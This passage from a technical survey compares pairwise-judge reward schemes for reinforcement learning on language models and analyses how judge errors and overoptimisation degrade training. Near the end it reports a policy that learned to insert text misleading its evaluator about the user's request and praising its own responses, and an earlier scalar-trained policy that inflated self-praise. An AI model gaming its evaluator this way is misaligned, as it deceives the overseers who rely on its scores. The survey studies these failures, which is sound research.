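BRPO uses this number directly as the advantage. Jia and colleagues argue that GRPO's standardisation is unnecessary because a random reference is as likely to be worse than another response as to be better, so the rewards average out to zero. This argument requires a consistent judge. If two responses are equally good and the judge votes twice at random, each has a one-in-four chance of winning both votes, so its expected reward is $0.25 - 0.75 = -0.5$. Training would then make both responses less probable. Jia and colleagues leave open whether inconsistent votes should earn 0 instead.

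A very good or very bad reference is another problem, because almost every response loses to it or beats it. BRPO drops a prompt if the absolute value of the average reward exceeds 0.6, so a group of 16 must contain between 4 and 12 wins to be kept. If the judge ranked all 16 responses consistently and the reference counted as a loss, BRPO would discard every group whose reference was among the best four or the worst three, which is 7 groups in 16.

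Jia and colleagues compared BRPO with GRPO using a scalar reward model, starting both from the same pretrained model. The scalar model was more accurate than BRPO's judge on fixed pairs, scoring 64.7 per cent against 57.5 on creative writing. But the BRPO policy wrote better on an in-house test, scored by a separate model that agreed well with human ratings. It rose from 1.23 to 3.84, while the scalar-trained policy rose to 2.83. The scalar-trained policy scored higher on the public benchmark WritingBench, 8.87 to 8.29, even though its responses had partly degenerated into gibberish. Its responses were also 45 per cent longer on average, and the passages in which it explained or praised its own work were seven times as long.

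The results were closer when both methods started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. The in-house scores were 3.93 for BRPO and 3.69 for the scalar model. Human evaluators preferred the BRPO response on 28 prompts, the scalar model's on 18, and neither on 120. If each method were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least this uneven across the 46 prompts with a preference would occur nearly one time in five. The experiments also changed the reward model and the algorithm together, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from drawing the reference from the group.

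### Every pair

Comparing every response with every other removes the luck of the reference. The usual reward is the win rate,

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 16 responses, each win rate rests on 15 matches, so one wrong verdict changes it by about 0.07. In BRPO, the same mistake turns a reward of 1 into −1.

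A pairwise judge can represent circular preferences, but reducing its verdicts to one number per response, such as a win rate, loses them. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three responses have a win rate of 0.5, so GRPO reinforces none of them.

NVIDIA compared every pair of responses when it trained Nemotron-Cascade 2, a language model from 2026, and gave the quality of the training signal as its reason. It used the same kind of judge as for Nemotron 3 Nano, but averaged the helpfulness scores that the judge gave each response across its matches instead of counting wins. The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, which makes 15,360 matches per update even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. This stage of training lasted about 30 updates, for a total of about 460,000 matches.

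### A circle of neighbours

For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had decided that 120 matches per prompt would take too much computation. It used the same group size but arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with the next. Each response was therefore in two matches, and its base reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

Let $h_i$ and $h_j$ be the helpfulness scores in a match and $q$ the ranking, where anything below 3.5 favours the first response. If the helpfulness scores are equal, the ranking breaks the tie:

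$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + (3.5 - q), \qquad h_j \leftarrow h_j + (q - 3.5).$$

Scores of 4 and 4 with a ranking of 2 therefore become 5.5 and 2.5. A full circle of four responses might look like this:

| Match | Helpfulness | Ranking | After the tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 and 4 | 2 | 5.5 and 2.5 |
| B and C | 4 and 3 | 3 | 4 and 3 |
| C and D | 4 and 2 | 2 | 4 and 2 |
| D and A | 2 and 4 | 5 | 2 and 4 |

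The base rewards are 4.75 for A, 3.25 for B, 3.5 for C and 2 for D. After GRPO standardises them, the advantages are about 1.41, −0.13, 0.13 and −1.41. B beat C in their match and the judge gave B a 4 both times, yet training makes B slightly less probable and C slightly more probable.

Two features of the scheme cause this. The first is the tie-break, which opens a gap of 3 points between A and B, whereas scores of 5 and 4 with the same ranking would have left a gap of 1. A judge that rates two responses as equally helpful can therefore separate them more than a judge that finds a difference. The second is the pairing, because C met the weak response D while B met the strong response A. The circle links all the responses through a chain of matches, but each response's average uses only its own two matches. The scheme therefore depends on the judge using the 1-to-5 scale consistently from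 one match to the next, which is the kind of absolute scoring that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

The circle does handle a constant position bias well. Each response comes first in one match and second in the other, so if the judge adds a constant bonus to whichever response comes first, every response's average score rises by half the bonus. GRPO removes this increase by subtracting the group's mean.

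### NVIDIA's control of length

When NVIDIA trained on the base reward alone, responses quickly grew longer. NVIDIA did not regard this as reward hacking, because most of the growth was in the policy's reasoning, and the judge is given only the final answer. Longer reasoning could therefore raise the reward only through its effect on the answer, much as models trained on mathematics learn to reason at greater length to solve more problems. This argument does not cover any growth in the answers themselves, which could affect the judgement directly. The extra reasoning also wasted computation, because the prompts at this stage seldom needed much of it.

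NVIDIA's remedy adjusts the reward according to length within the group, separately for reasoning and answer. For reasoning of length $\ell_i$, it first computes a weight that is 1 for the shortest response and 0 for the longest, then subtracts the group's average weight:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \tilde w_i = w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j.$$

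After the same calculation for the answers, the reward becomes

$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}.$$

Suppose A, B, C and D used 2,000, 1,000, 5,000 and 3,000 reasoning tokens. Their weights are 0.75, 1, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5625. The reasoning term adds 0.22 to B's reward and subtracts 0.28 from C's, so B moves ahead of C, by 3.47 to 3.22. The adjustments always sum to zero across the group.

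NVIDIA also gives a bonus of 0.5 to the response with the shortest reasoning and another 0.5 to the one with the shortest answer. A response can get either bonus only if its base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile. In the example, B has the shortest reasoning but would get no bonus because its base reward is too low. This condition keeps the policy from earning the bonus with short, poor responses.

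Verbosity fell by 30 per cent during training without any loss of accuracy. However, the formula sets no target length. It uses only the shortest and longest responses in the group, so a spread of 10 tokens counts as much as a spread of 10,000, and the pressure to be brief does not ease as responses get shorter.

### Random pairs

The cheapest scheme in the table gives each response a single opponent. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, split each group into random pairs and have the judge compare each pair in both orders. With 16 responses that takes 16 judgements. If the two verdicts disagree, both responses drop out of the update. Otherwise the loser gets a reward of −1 and the winner gets

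$$\frac{\text{length of the shortest winner}}{\text{length of this winner}}.$$

Both rewards can be multiplied by a constant. Suppose three pairs in a group of eight responses have clear winners, which are 100, 150 and 300 words long. The winners get rewards of 1, 0.67 and 0.33, and the three losers get −1 each. After standardisation over these six responses, the winners' advantages are about 1.36, 0.97 and 0.58, and each loser's is −0.97. The 300-word winner is therefore reinforced less than half as much as the 100-word winner.

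The result of a single match depends heavily on chance, since a good response can be paired with a better one. But if the judge is always right, the response ranked $k$th out of $N$ beats a random opponent with probability $(N-k)/(N-1)$, which is also its win rate over all pairs. Random pairing therefore gives each response the same reward on average as comparing all pairs. It needs fewer comparisons but adds noise, which more prompts or smaller updates can average out.

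The method, called PPR-GDE, also rewards variety, because training tends to make a policy's responses more alike. It converts each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then measures how far that vector is from the centre of a small subgroup of responses. The most distant response gets a diversity reward of 1 and the nearest gets 0, unless the distances are too similar for the difference to matter.

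Cao and colleagues tested PPR-GDE on role-play with small models. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it scored 4.99 for keeping to a character's style, against 4.88 for GRPO with scalar rewards. Its responses to a prompt fell into 2.27 clusters of meaning on average, against 1.98 for GRPO and 3.28 before training. They also removed one component at a time, which allows a cleaner comparison. With pairwise rewards but no diversity reward, the model scored 4.97 for style and 2.81 for general knowledge in character, against 4.88 and 2.51 for GRPO. Pairwise rewards therefore helped without the diversity reward, though the style scores leave little room for improvement. Adding the diversity reward raised the number of clusters from 1.84 to 2.27 but lowered the knowledge score to 2.60.

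When the team added the diversity term to scalar rewards, the style score fell from 4.88 to 4.22, so the term seems to have overwhelmed the scalar rewards. The score fell less when they added the term to pairwise rewards.

### Tournaments

A knockout tournament gives the strongest responses more matches. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used knockouts to train a policy that searches the web and writes research reports. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight reports, and a judge with a list of criteria for that prompt compared them in random pairs. The four winners met in a second round, and the two remaining reports met in a final, for a total of $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$ matches.

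Each win earns a point, so the champion finishes with 3 points, the runner-up with 2, the losing semi-finalists with 1 each, and the other four with none. That treats half the group as equally bad, and in one draw out of seven the second-best report meets the best one in the first round and scores nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the tournament with new draws and added up the points. If $s_i$ is a report's total, its reward is

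$$R_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}},$$

plus 1 if the report follows the required format.

They compared this reward with independent scoring, using the average of five methods, and with win rates over every pair. The scores are from Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks, and the hours are for the first pass through the training data:

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours | Score after first pass | Score after second pass |
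|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 8 | 11.5 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
| Every pair | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

Comparisons did better than independent scores on average, though the best of the five independent methods reached 50.71 after the second pass, slightly above the result from comparing every pair. The number of judge calls is a poor guide to training time. One tournament needed fewer calls than independent scoring but took five times as long, partly because each round has to wait for the one before.

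The ranking of the comparison schemes is much less certain. Scores go up and down as the number of tournaments increases, although more tournaments should give a more accurate reward, and the run with three tournaments lost more than four points in its second pass. Yang and colleagues suggest that different settings suit different stages of training, but variation between runs would explain the pattern just as well. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was also the judge in both training and evaluation, so the scores may partly measure how well the policy learned that model's preferences, although Yang and colleagues report that the method also works with other judges.

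*Tournament-GRPO* also tested larger matches, in which the judge read four reports at once and picked two. Each tournament takes three calls to the judge, and using eight tournaments gave the highest score after the second pass, 55.09. But *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026), a paper on training image generators, found that adding a worse candidate to the set can change which image a judge picks as the best. It instead compares images in pairs and rewards each one with its Copeland score, the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. On one automatic measure of image quality, a generator trained with this reward had a win rate against the original model 6.0 percentage points higher than one trained with the *Tournament-GRPO* reward, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.1 to 9.9.

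Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, also found no advantage for tournaments over comparing every pair. They trained travel-planning agents on groups of eight responses and measured how often the agents' plans beat a set of baseline plans. Comparing every pair gave a win rate of 32.9 per cent. A double-elimination tournament, in which a response is eliminated after two defeats, gave 30.2 per cent, and a Swiss tournament, which pairs responses with equal records, gave 28.3 per cent.

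A seeded knockout came closest to the full set of pairs, with 32.5 per cent. The judge first compares each response with an anchor, the response that the policy writes when it always picks the most probable next token. The results seed the bracket so that the strongest responses don't meet in the early rounds. For $N$ responses, seeding and knockout together take $2N - 2$ matches. That is 14 for a group of eight, compared with 28 for every pair. The seeding matches alone gave only 27.8 per cent. They measure how far each response is from the anchor, but they separate the other responses poorly.

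Zhang and colleagues turned to rankings because scoring each response independently gave too little information. When their judge scored responses repeatedly, its scores for a single response varied about as much as its scores across the group. They convert the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, so the rewards can no longer bunch together. But the order can still be wrong. In a group of eight, the top response always gets an advantage of about 1.5, even if all eight are equally good and the judge ranked them by chance.

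In the main travel experiment in *ArenaRL*, agents trained with the seeded knockout reached a win rate of 41.8 per cent, against 16.4 per cent for GRPO with independent scores. This gap overstates the benefit of ranking, because the *ArenaRL* judge also read the agents' reasoning and tool use, while the GRPO judge read only the final answers.

### Reusing earlier judgements

All the schemes that compare responses within a group throw their verdicts away after each update. One way to avoid repeated comparisons is to compare responses only while training the judge. *IRPM* (2026) trains a generative judge on groups of judgements about preferred and rejected responses, and the judge then scores each response on its own.

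*RankBuffer* (2026) keeps the comparisons during policy training but reuses their results. For every prompt it stores a few earlier responses, called anchors, in order from worst to best. The judge reads the anchors and decides where a new response belongs among them. If several new responses land in the same gap, the judge ranks those against one another. This gives a complete order for the group, and a response with $q$ others below it receives the reward

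$$R = -1 + \frac{2q}{N-1}.$$

The anchors change as the policy improves. A response that beats the best anchor can become the new top anchor, a gap between anchors that is crowded with responses gets a new anchor in the middle, and anchors that no longer have new responses near them are dropped.

In a test with 1,000 prompts, eight responses per prompt and four passes through the data, the method used 36,900 judge calls for 32,000 responses. Comparing every pair once would have taken 112,000 calls. The method averaged 57.27 on four benchmarks, 3.83 points above the best method that scored responses independently. It was almost level with the strongest ranking method and used less than half as many judge tokens. As in *Tournament-GRPO*, the same model acted as judge in training and evaluation.

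The experiments also tested whether the scale needs updating. When the anchors came from an existing dataset, updating them throughout training raised the average score from 55.01 to 57.27. But when they came from the policy's own first responses, a scale frozen after the first pass scored higher (56.54) than one that kept changing (55.34).

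## Why a judge becomes unreliable as the policy changes

Developers usually freeze the judge before training the policy, as Sun and van der Schaar note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). The judge's reliability still changes, because the stories it compares become different as the policy changes.

Training the policy makes the judge's mistakes more common and leads the policy to produce responses unlike those the judge was trained on. It also shrinks the differences the judge has to detect, and it can spread a fault to every response, so that comparing responses can't reveal it. Scalar reward models have all these problems too, but pairwise comparison makes some milder and others worse.

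### How training multiplies a mistake

Training with a KL penalty has a best solution that can be written down exactly. For a single prompt, the objective introduced earlier becomes

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the solution with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

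$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Only the reward and the logarithm differ between responses, so the logarithm must equal $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, whether the reward is right or wrong.

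Suppose 1 per cent of the reference model's stories close with a trite moral. They are no better than the others, but the judge overrates them by 1 unit and gives all other stories the same reward. At the optimum, their share is $0.01\,e^{1/\beta}/(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{1/\beta})$:

| β | Multiplier | Stories with a moral | Pairs with exactly one such story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1% | 2% |
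| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 0.9% |

If a flawed type of story has reference probability $p$, it makes up more than half of the policy's output once the judge overrates it by more than $\beta \log\frac{1-p}{p}$. This threshold is $4.6\beta$ for a flaw with a probability of 1 per cent, and only three times as high, $13.8\beta$, for a flaw with a probability of one in a million. In practice, rare flaws are less likely to spread than this formula suggests, because the policy has to write a flawed story before the judge can reward it. A run that samples 10,000 responses has only a 1 per cent chance of producing a one-in-a-million flaw.

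The formula is proved, but training may not reach the optimum it describes. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) proves a similar result for GRPO with very large groups and no cap on the size of updates, with the standardised reward in place of $r$. With the penalty weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the optimum would multiply the probability of a response whose reward is one standard deviation above average by $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion, before normalisation. Runs stop long before that, so the number and size of the updates probably limit how far the policy moves more than the penalty does.

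Using win rates as the reward makes a given β more restrictive. Suppose stories with a moral make up a share $s$ of the policy's output and beat other stories with probability $q$. Against random opponents from the same policy, they win $s/2 + q(1-s)$ of their matches, and the others win $(1-q)s + (1-s)/2$. The difference is $q - 1/2$, whatever the value of $s$. If the judge overrates the moral by 1 unit on the Bradley–Terry scale, $q$ is about 0.73, so stories with a moral lead by only 0.23 in reward. With β at 0.1, their share would then be 9 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent under the original score. GRPO cancels this benefit because it standardises the rewards, which removes their overall scale.

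Online DPO has the opposite problem if the judge outputs only a letter. If the judge picked the moral 73 times in 100, the loss would be lowest when the moral's relative probability had grown by $e^{1/\beta}$, as before. But a judge that always picks the letter to which it assigns the higher probability will choose the moral every time, even if the difference is slight. The loss then keeps falling as the moral's relative probability grows, for any positive β. Zhao notes that DPO tends to do this when labels are nearly unanimous, and describes a related method, IPO, that aims for a fixed margin instead.

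### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty restrains good and bad changes alike. A β of 0.5 limits the trite moral to 7 per cent of stories, and it would also limit a better kind of ending to 7 per cent if that ending started equally rare and earned the same extra reward.

The KL penalty is also weak against large changes in the probability of rare responses. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show that the KL-regularised optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to about $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of the reward. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the probability ratio rather than its logarithm. This lowers the limit to about $1 + R/\beta$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11, ignoring constant factors.

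Even a KL divergence close to zero doesn't guarantee that a higher reward reflects better quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as quality plus error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then produce an error of size $t$ with probability $c/t$ and gain about $c$ in average reward. As $t$ grows, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain remains. Since $c$ can be any size, the average reward can be made arbitrarily large without any improvement in quality.

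Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the quality of the optimal policy without limit. The two scalar reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring nonsense also found little to exploit. A policy that used the best example 1 per cent of the time would gain only 0.026 in reward for a KL divergence of 13.35. But they think real errors probably depend on quality, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

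Win rates rule out this extreme failure because they are bounded between 0 and 1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) offers some evidence that they help in image generation. Training directly on a scalar model's scores made the images drift towards a dark style. Converting the same scores into win rates over every pair greatly reduced the drift, so the improvement did not come from a better reward model. A bounded reward can still favour a mediocre pattern such as the trite moral.

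### Responses outside the judge's training data

A judge can have high static accuracy and still make a mistake that later dominates training. Before training, only 2 per cent of story pairs contain exactly one story with a moral. If the judge gets all of those wrong and every other pair right, its static accuracy is 98 per cent. On pairs from the optimal policy, its accuracy falls to 87 per cent at a β of 0.5 and to 52 per cent at 0.2. At 0.1 it rises to 99 per cent, because almost every story now has a moral and the judge rarely has to compare a story that has one with a story that doesn't. Testing the judge on fresh pairs from the policy would therefore show high accuracy when its mistake had done the most damage.

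Huang and colleagues give a general bound on how well accuracy carries over to a new policy. Their coverage coefficient is the average probability ratio over the new policy's responses:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error in reward differences between pairs from the reference model, the average error in the reward difference between a new response and a reference response is at most about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. In the example, $C$ is 1.4, 36 and 99 for the three values of β, so the bound is about 1.2, 6 and 10 times $\varepsilon$. The real error may be much smaller, because a judge can generalise well to new responses, but high accuracy on reference pairs doesn't guarantee that it will.

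One of their examples shows what can happen when the data leave the judge's errors undetermined. With $n = 10$, it has these four possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | True quality | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

If the training pairs contain neither the excellent nor the bad response, the learned reward fits the data exactly as well as the true one. At a β of 0.2, the KL-regularised policy then gives the bad response 53 per cent of the time. The policy's average quality is 0.22, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. The best β raises this to only about 0.34, whereas always giving the safe response would score 0.50. Huang and colleagues prove that, with the chi-squared penalty and a suitable β, the shortfall from the safe response shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$,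 where $n$ is the number of training pairs.

The data must cover more policies if preferences can be circular. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chi-squared method only needs data that cover the policy it is trying to match. Huang and colleagues prove that this coverage is not enough for any method under general pairwise preferences, where the aim is a policy that no other policy beats on average. This is probably because a Bradley–Terry score learned from comparisons with common responses also predicts comparisons with rare ones, whereas under general preferences any pair may be an exception. Their iterative method for general preferences needs broader coverage, though not of every possible policy.

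Later responses can mislead a judge even if they contain nothing unusual, because people may start to value different qualities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a pairwise judge to train an open language model on conversation. Every two weeks, annotators compared responses from the latest versions of the model and rated them on nine attributes. For the early, weaker versions, the most important attribute was coverage, or whether a response dealt with the whole request. Later, coverage mattered less and focus, the absence of tangents and filler, mattered more. Once most responses cover the whole request, coverage may no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. A judge that had learned the right balance from early responses would then favour more detailed responses than readers wanted.

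The same ratings suggest that circular preferences matter little in ordinary conversation. A single underlying quality factor correlated at 0.95 with people's overall preferences, as a Bradley–Terry model would predict. Circular preferences may matter more in fiction, where readers' tastes vary more.

### From reward errors to policy errors

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) studies a policy formed by multiplying the reference distribution by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the learned reward. Random Gaussian vectors stand in for prompts and responses. The true reward depends on one hidden direction among many, and a two-layer network has to find that direction and then fit the reward.

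They prove that errors in $\hat r$ reduce the policy's true reward by at most

$$\frac{2M}{\beta}\,D\,\min_c \lVert \hat r - r^* - c \rVert.$$

$M$ is the largest absolute value of the true reward $r^*$ in the region studied, and the last factor is the root-mean-square error on the weighted training data. The constant $c$ is included because adding the same amount to every reward does not change the policy. $D$ measures how poorly the training data cover the path from the ideal policy to the learned one. A small average error therefore gives little assurance if β is small or coverage is poor.

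Lowering β can also require far more data. Higuchi and colleagues analyse an idealised method that gives training examples with high labels more weight. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, one part of the bound is proportional to $\beta^{-1.375}\,T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of training examples. Keeping that part unchanged when β is halved then requires about 45 times as many examples, even if $D$ stays the same. A more realistic method takes the weights from an earlier learned reward. This adds a factor to the bound, and that factor can become large if the earlier reward concentrates the weights on a narrow region.

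These results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that errors grow this fast in practice. Higuchi and colleagues present the extra factor as a mechanism behind overoptimisation, but the link to language models is an interpretation. Extending it to pairwise judges is conjecture, and seems most plausible when a judge compares every response with a fixed reference, because each response then has a fixed reward. A response's win rate within a group changes as the rest of the policy changes, and the theory does not cover that case.

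### Differences that become harder to detect

A fixed reference becomes less informative as the policy improves. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response equal in quality to the reference wins 50 per cent of its comparisons, and a response 1 unit better wins 73 per cent. Responses 4 and 5 units better win 98.2 and 99.3 per cent. Each pair differs in quality by 1 unit, but the difference in reward shrinks from 23 percentage points to about 1.

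Reflection AI's fixed anchor responses led to saturated rewards, from the start of training with easy anchors and by the end with anchors from mid-sized models. Reading the reward directly from the judge's preference logits also caused saturation, giving nearly the maximum reward for slight or non-existent improvements. Reflection AI instead used verdicts on a five-level scale, from strongly unfavourable to strongly favourable.

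GRPO's standardisation restores the size of the gap but also magnifies noise. Suppose a group has two responses, and random variation in the verdicts adds an error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points to each reward. The better response almost always gets the higher reward when the gap is 23 points, but when the gap is 1 point, the worse response gets the higher reward 34 per cent of the time and still receives the full advantage of 1.

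In larger groups, saturation also distorts the advantages. If four responses are 1, 4, 5 and 6 units better than the reference, their win rates are 0.731, 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, which standardise to advantages of −1.73, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.63. Standardising the underlying scores instead would give −1.60, 0, 0.53 and 1.07. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the saturated reward mainly separates the worst response from the other three, which receive almost the same advantage. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) found that fixed rubrics can saturate in a similar way once every response meets their criteria.

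Opponents drawn from the policy's own group of responses always keep up with the policy, but if the responses become more alike, the judge has to make closer decisions. In a test by *Elo-Evolve* (2026), pairwise verdicts were correct 63.5 per cent of the time when responses were two quality levels apart, but only 55.1 per cent when they were one level apart. Scoring each response separately may not help, because it did worse in the test, with almost no relation between the scores and expert judgements.

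Forcing the judge to name a winner hides this uncertainty. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two small commercial models to score pairs of responses out of 10 and to choose between them. The average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, and neither model showed a significant overall difference between the two sets of responses. Both still picked winners, and their choices often changed when the researchers repeated a comparison.

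How much the judge's noise affects training depends on its size relative to the real spread in quality. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) writes a response's observed difference from the group's average as the true difference plus the judge's error, minus the group's average error. If the noise is as large as the spread in quality, a response one standard deviation better than the average of a group of eight gets an advantage with the wrong sign about 14 per cent of the time. If the spread halves and the noise stays the same, this rises to 30 per cent. Most responses lie closer to the average, so their advantages have the wrong sign more often.

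Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, these uncertain groups have as much influence as any other. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would reduce their influence. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) left out the division when training on open-ended tasks with a scalar reward model, and both quality and variety improved. The same should hold for noisy win rates, though that experiment did not test them.

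### Faults that every response shares

If every response in a group has the same fault, comparisons within the group cannot penalise it. Let $f$ be the cost of the fault and $q_i$ the quality of response $i$ without it. The difference between two responses is

$$(q_i - f) - (q_j - f) = q_i - q_j,$$

so the fault cancels, even if the judge would recognise it beside a response that lacked it.

A scalar reward with a group average has the same problem. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so if the reward model lowers every reward by $f$, the mean also falls by $f$ and the differences from it don't change. If the responses are otherwise equally good, their rewards are identical and the group provides no signal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) excludes such groups from its analysis because their standard deviation is zero. However, a scalar model's average reward before subtraction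 can fall as the fault spreads, which lets developers notice it. They can't detect it from win rates within a group, which always average one half.

Comparing the responses with a fixed reference that lacks the fault also provides a warning, because their win rates fall. But GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a fault shared by the whole group still goes unpenalised. Reflection AI uses the same cancellation to remove position bias. It keeps the policy response and anchor in the same order for every comparison on a given prompt, so the bias affects the whole group equally. BRPO, the method from *Writing-Zero*, leaves the fault unpenalised even though it subtracts no average, because its reference comes from the policy's own group and shares the fault.

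Penalising a shared fault therefore requires a standard from outside the group and an update that does not subtract the group's average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tested such an update on school mathematics problems, where a program checks the answers. Subtracting the group mean raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points in small groups, because groups with all answers right or all wrong gave no training signal. Rewarding each correct answer with 1 and each wrong answer with −1, without subtracting the mean, worked much better. Larger groups made up much of the difference because they more often contained both right and wrong answers. For stories, the outside standard would have to come from a judge or a reference response, and either can also become unreliable.

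When responses share a fault, it cancels out in the comparison, and minor differences can determine their relative scores. *EFRame* (2025) describes this for rewards that combine correctness with features such as length. If every answer in a group is wrong, length alone can determine the advantages, so the model may learn to give shorter wrong answers. A judge comparing equally flawed stories could similarly reinforce incidental features of style.

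A fault that has spread this far is difficult to remove even with a better judge. In the example with a β of 0.1, 93 per cent of groups of 16 would consist entirely of stories with a trite moral. Correcting how the judge scores morals would not change the comparisons in those groups. The pressure to drop the moral would have to come from the other 7 per cent of groups, in which at least one story ends without one, and from the KL penalty, which would still pull the policy towards the reference model, where morals are rare.

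## What training runs show about the decline

Training a policy against a judge raises the scores the judge gives, whether or not the responses improve, so detecting a decline requires a second measure of quality. Researchers have used gold evaluators, outside benchmarks and human raters, though each of these can miss some flaws.

### Detecting a decline

Most experiments use a gold evaluator because it can cheaply rate thousands of responses from every stage of a run. It exposes mistakes that only the training judge makes, but not mistakes that both models make. Shared mistakes are likely if the gold evaluator labelled the judge's training data, or if both models were built from the same pretrained model. At least one of these is true of most of the experiments below.

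An outside benchmark has new prompts and usually a new judge, but on open-ended tasks that judge is normally another language model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small policy, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise thinking judge. The policy scored 90.8 per cent on the creative-writing part of the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4) and the far larger DeepSeek-R1 (89.2). Its outputs contained text that misled the benchmark's judge, GPT-4.1, about the user's request and praised the response's own quality. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training. The gold evaluator also rated the policy highly, so two separate checks missed the problem, and only reading the outputs revealed it.

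Human votes are the most direct measure, but they are expensive. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected 12,190 votes, about 2,000 per model, and each model's rating still had a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Tracking one training run through 47 snapshots with the same precision would take about 48,000 votes. People can also prefer a response that only appears to be what they wanted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) names this source of error as the main limitation of its experiments.

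### The original gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human votes by using a large reward model in place of people. This gold model was a 6-billion-parameter scalar reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project on training language models to follow instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and then optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model had supplied the labels, its score measured exactly what the smaller models were meant to learn.

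The team used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy stays the same and writes $n$ responses, and the reward model picks one. This gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the original policy, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, and the original policy's score set to zero, these formulas fitted the results. The peaks follow from setting each derivative to zero:

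| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

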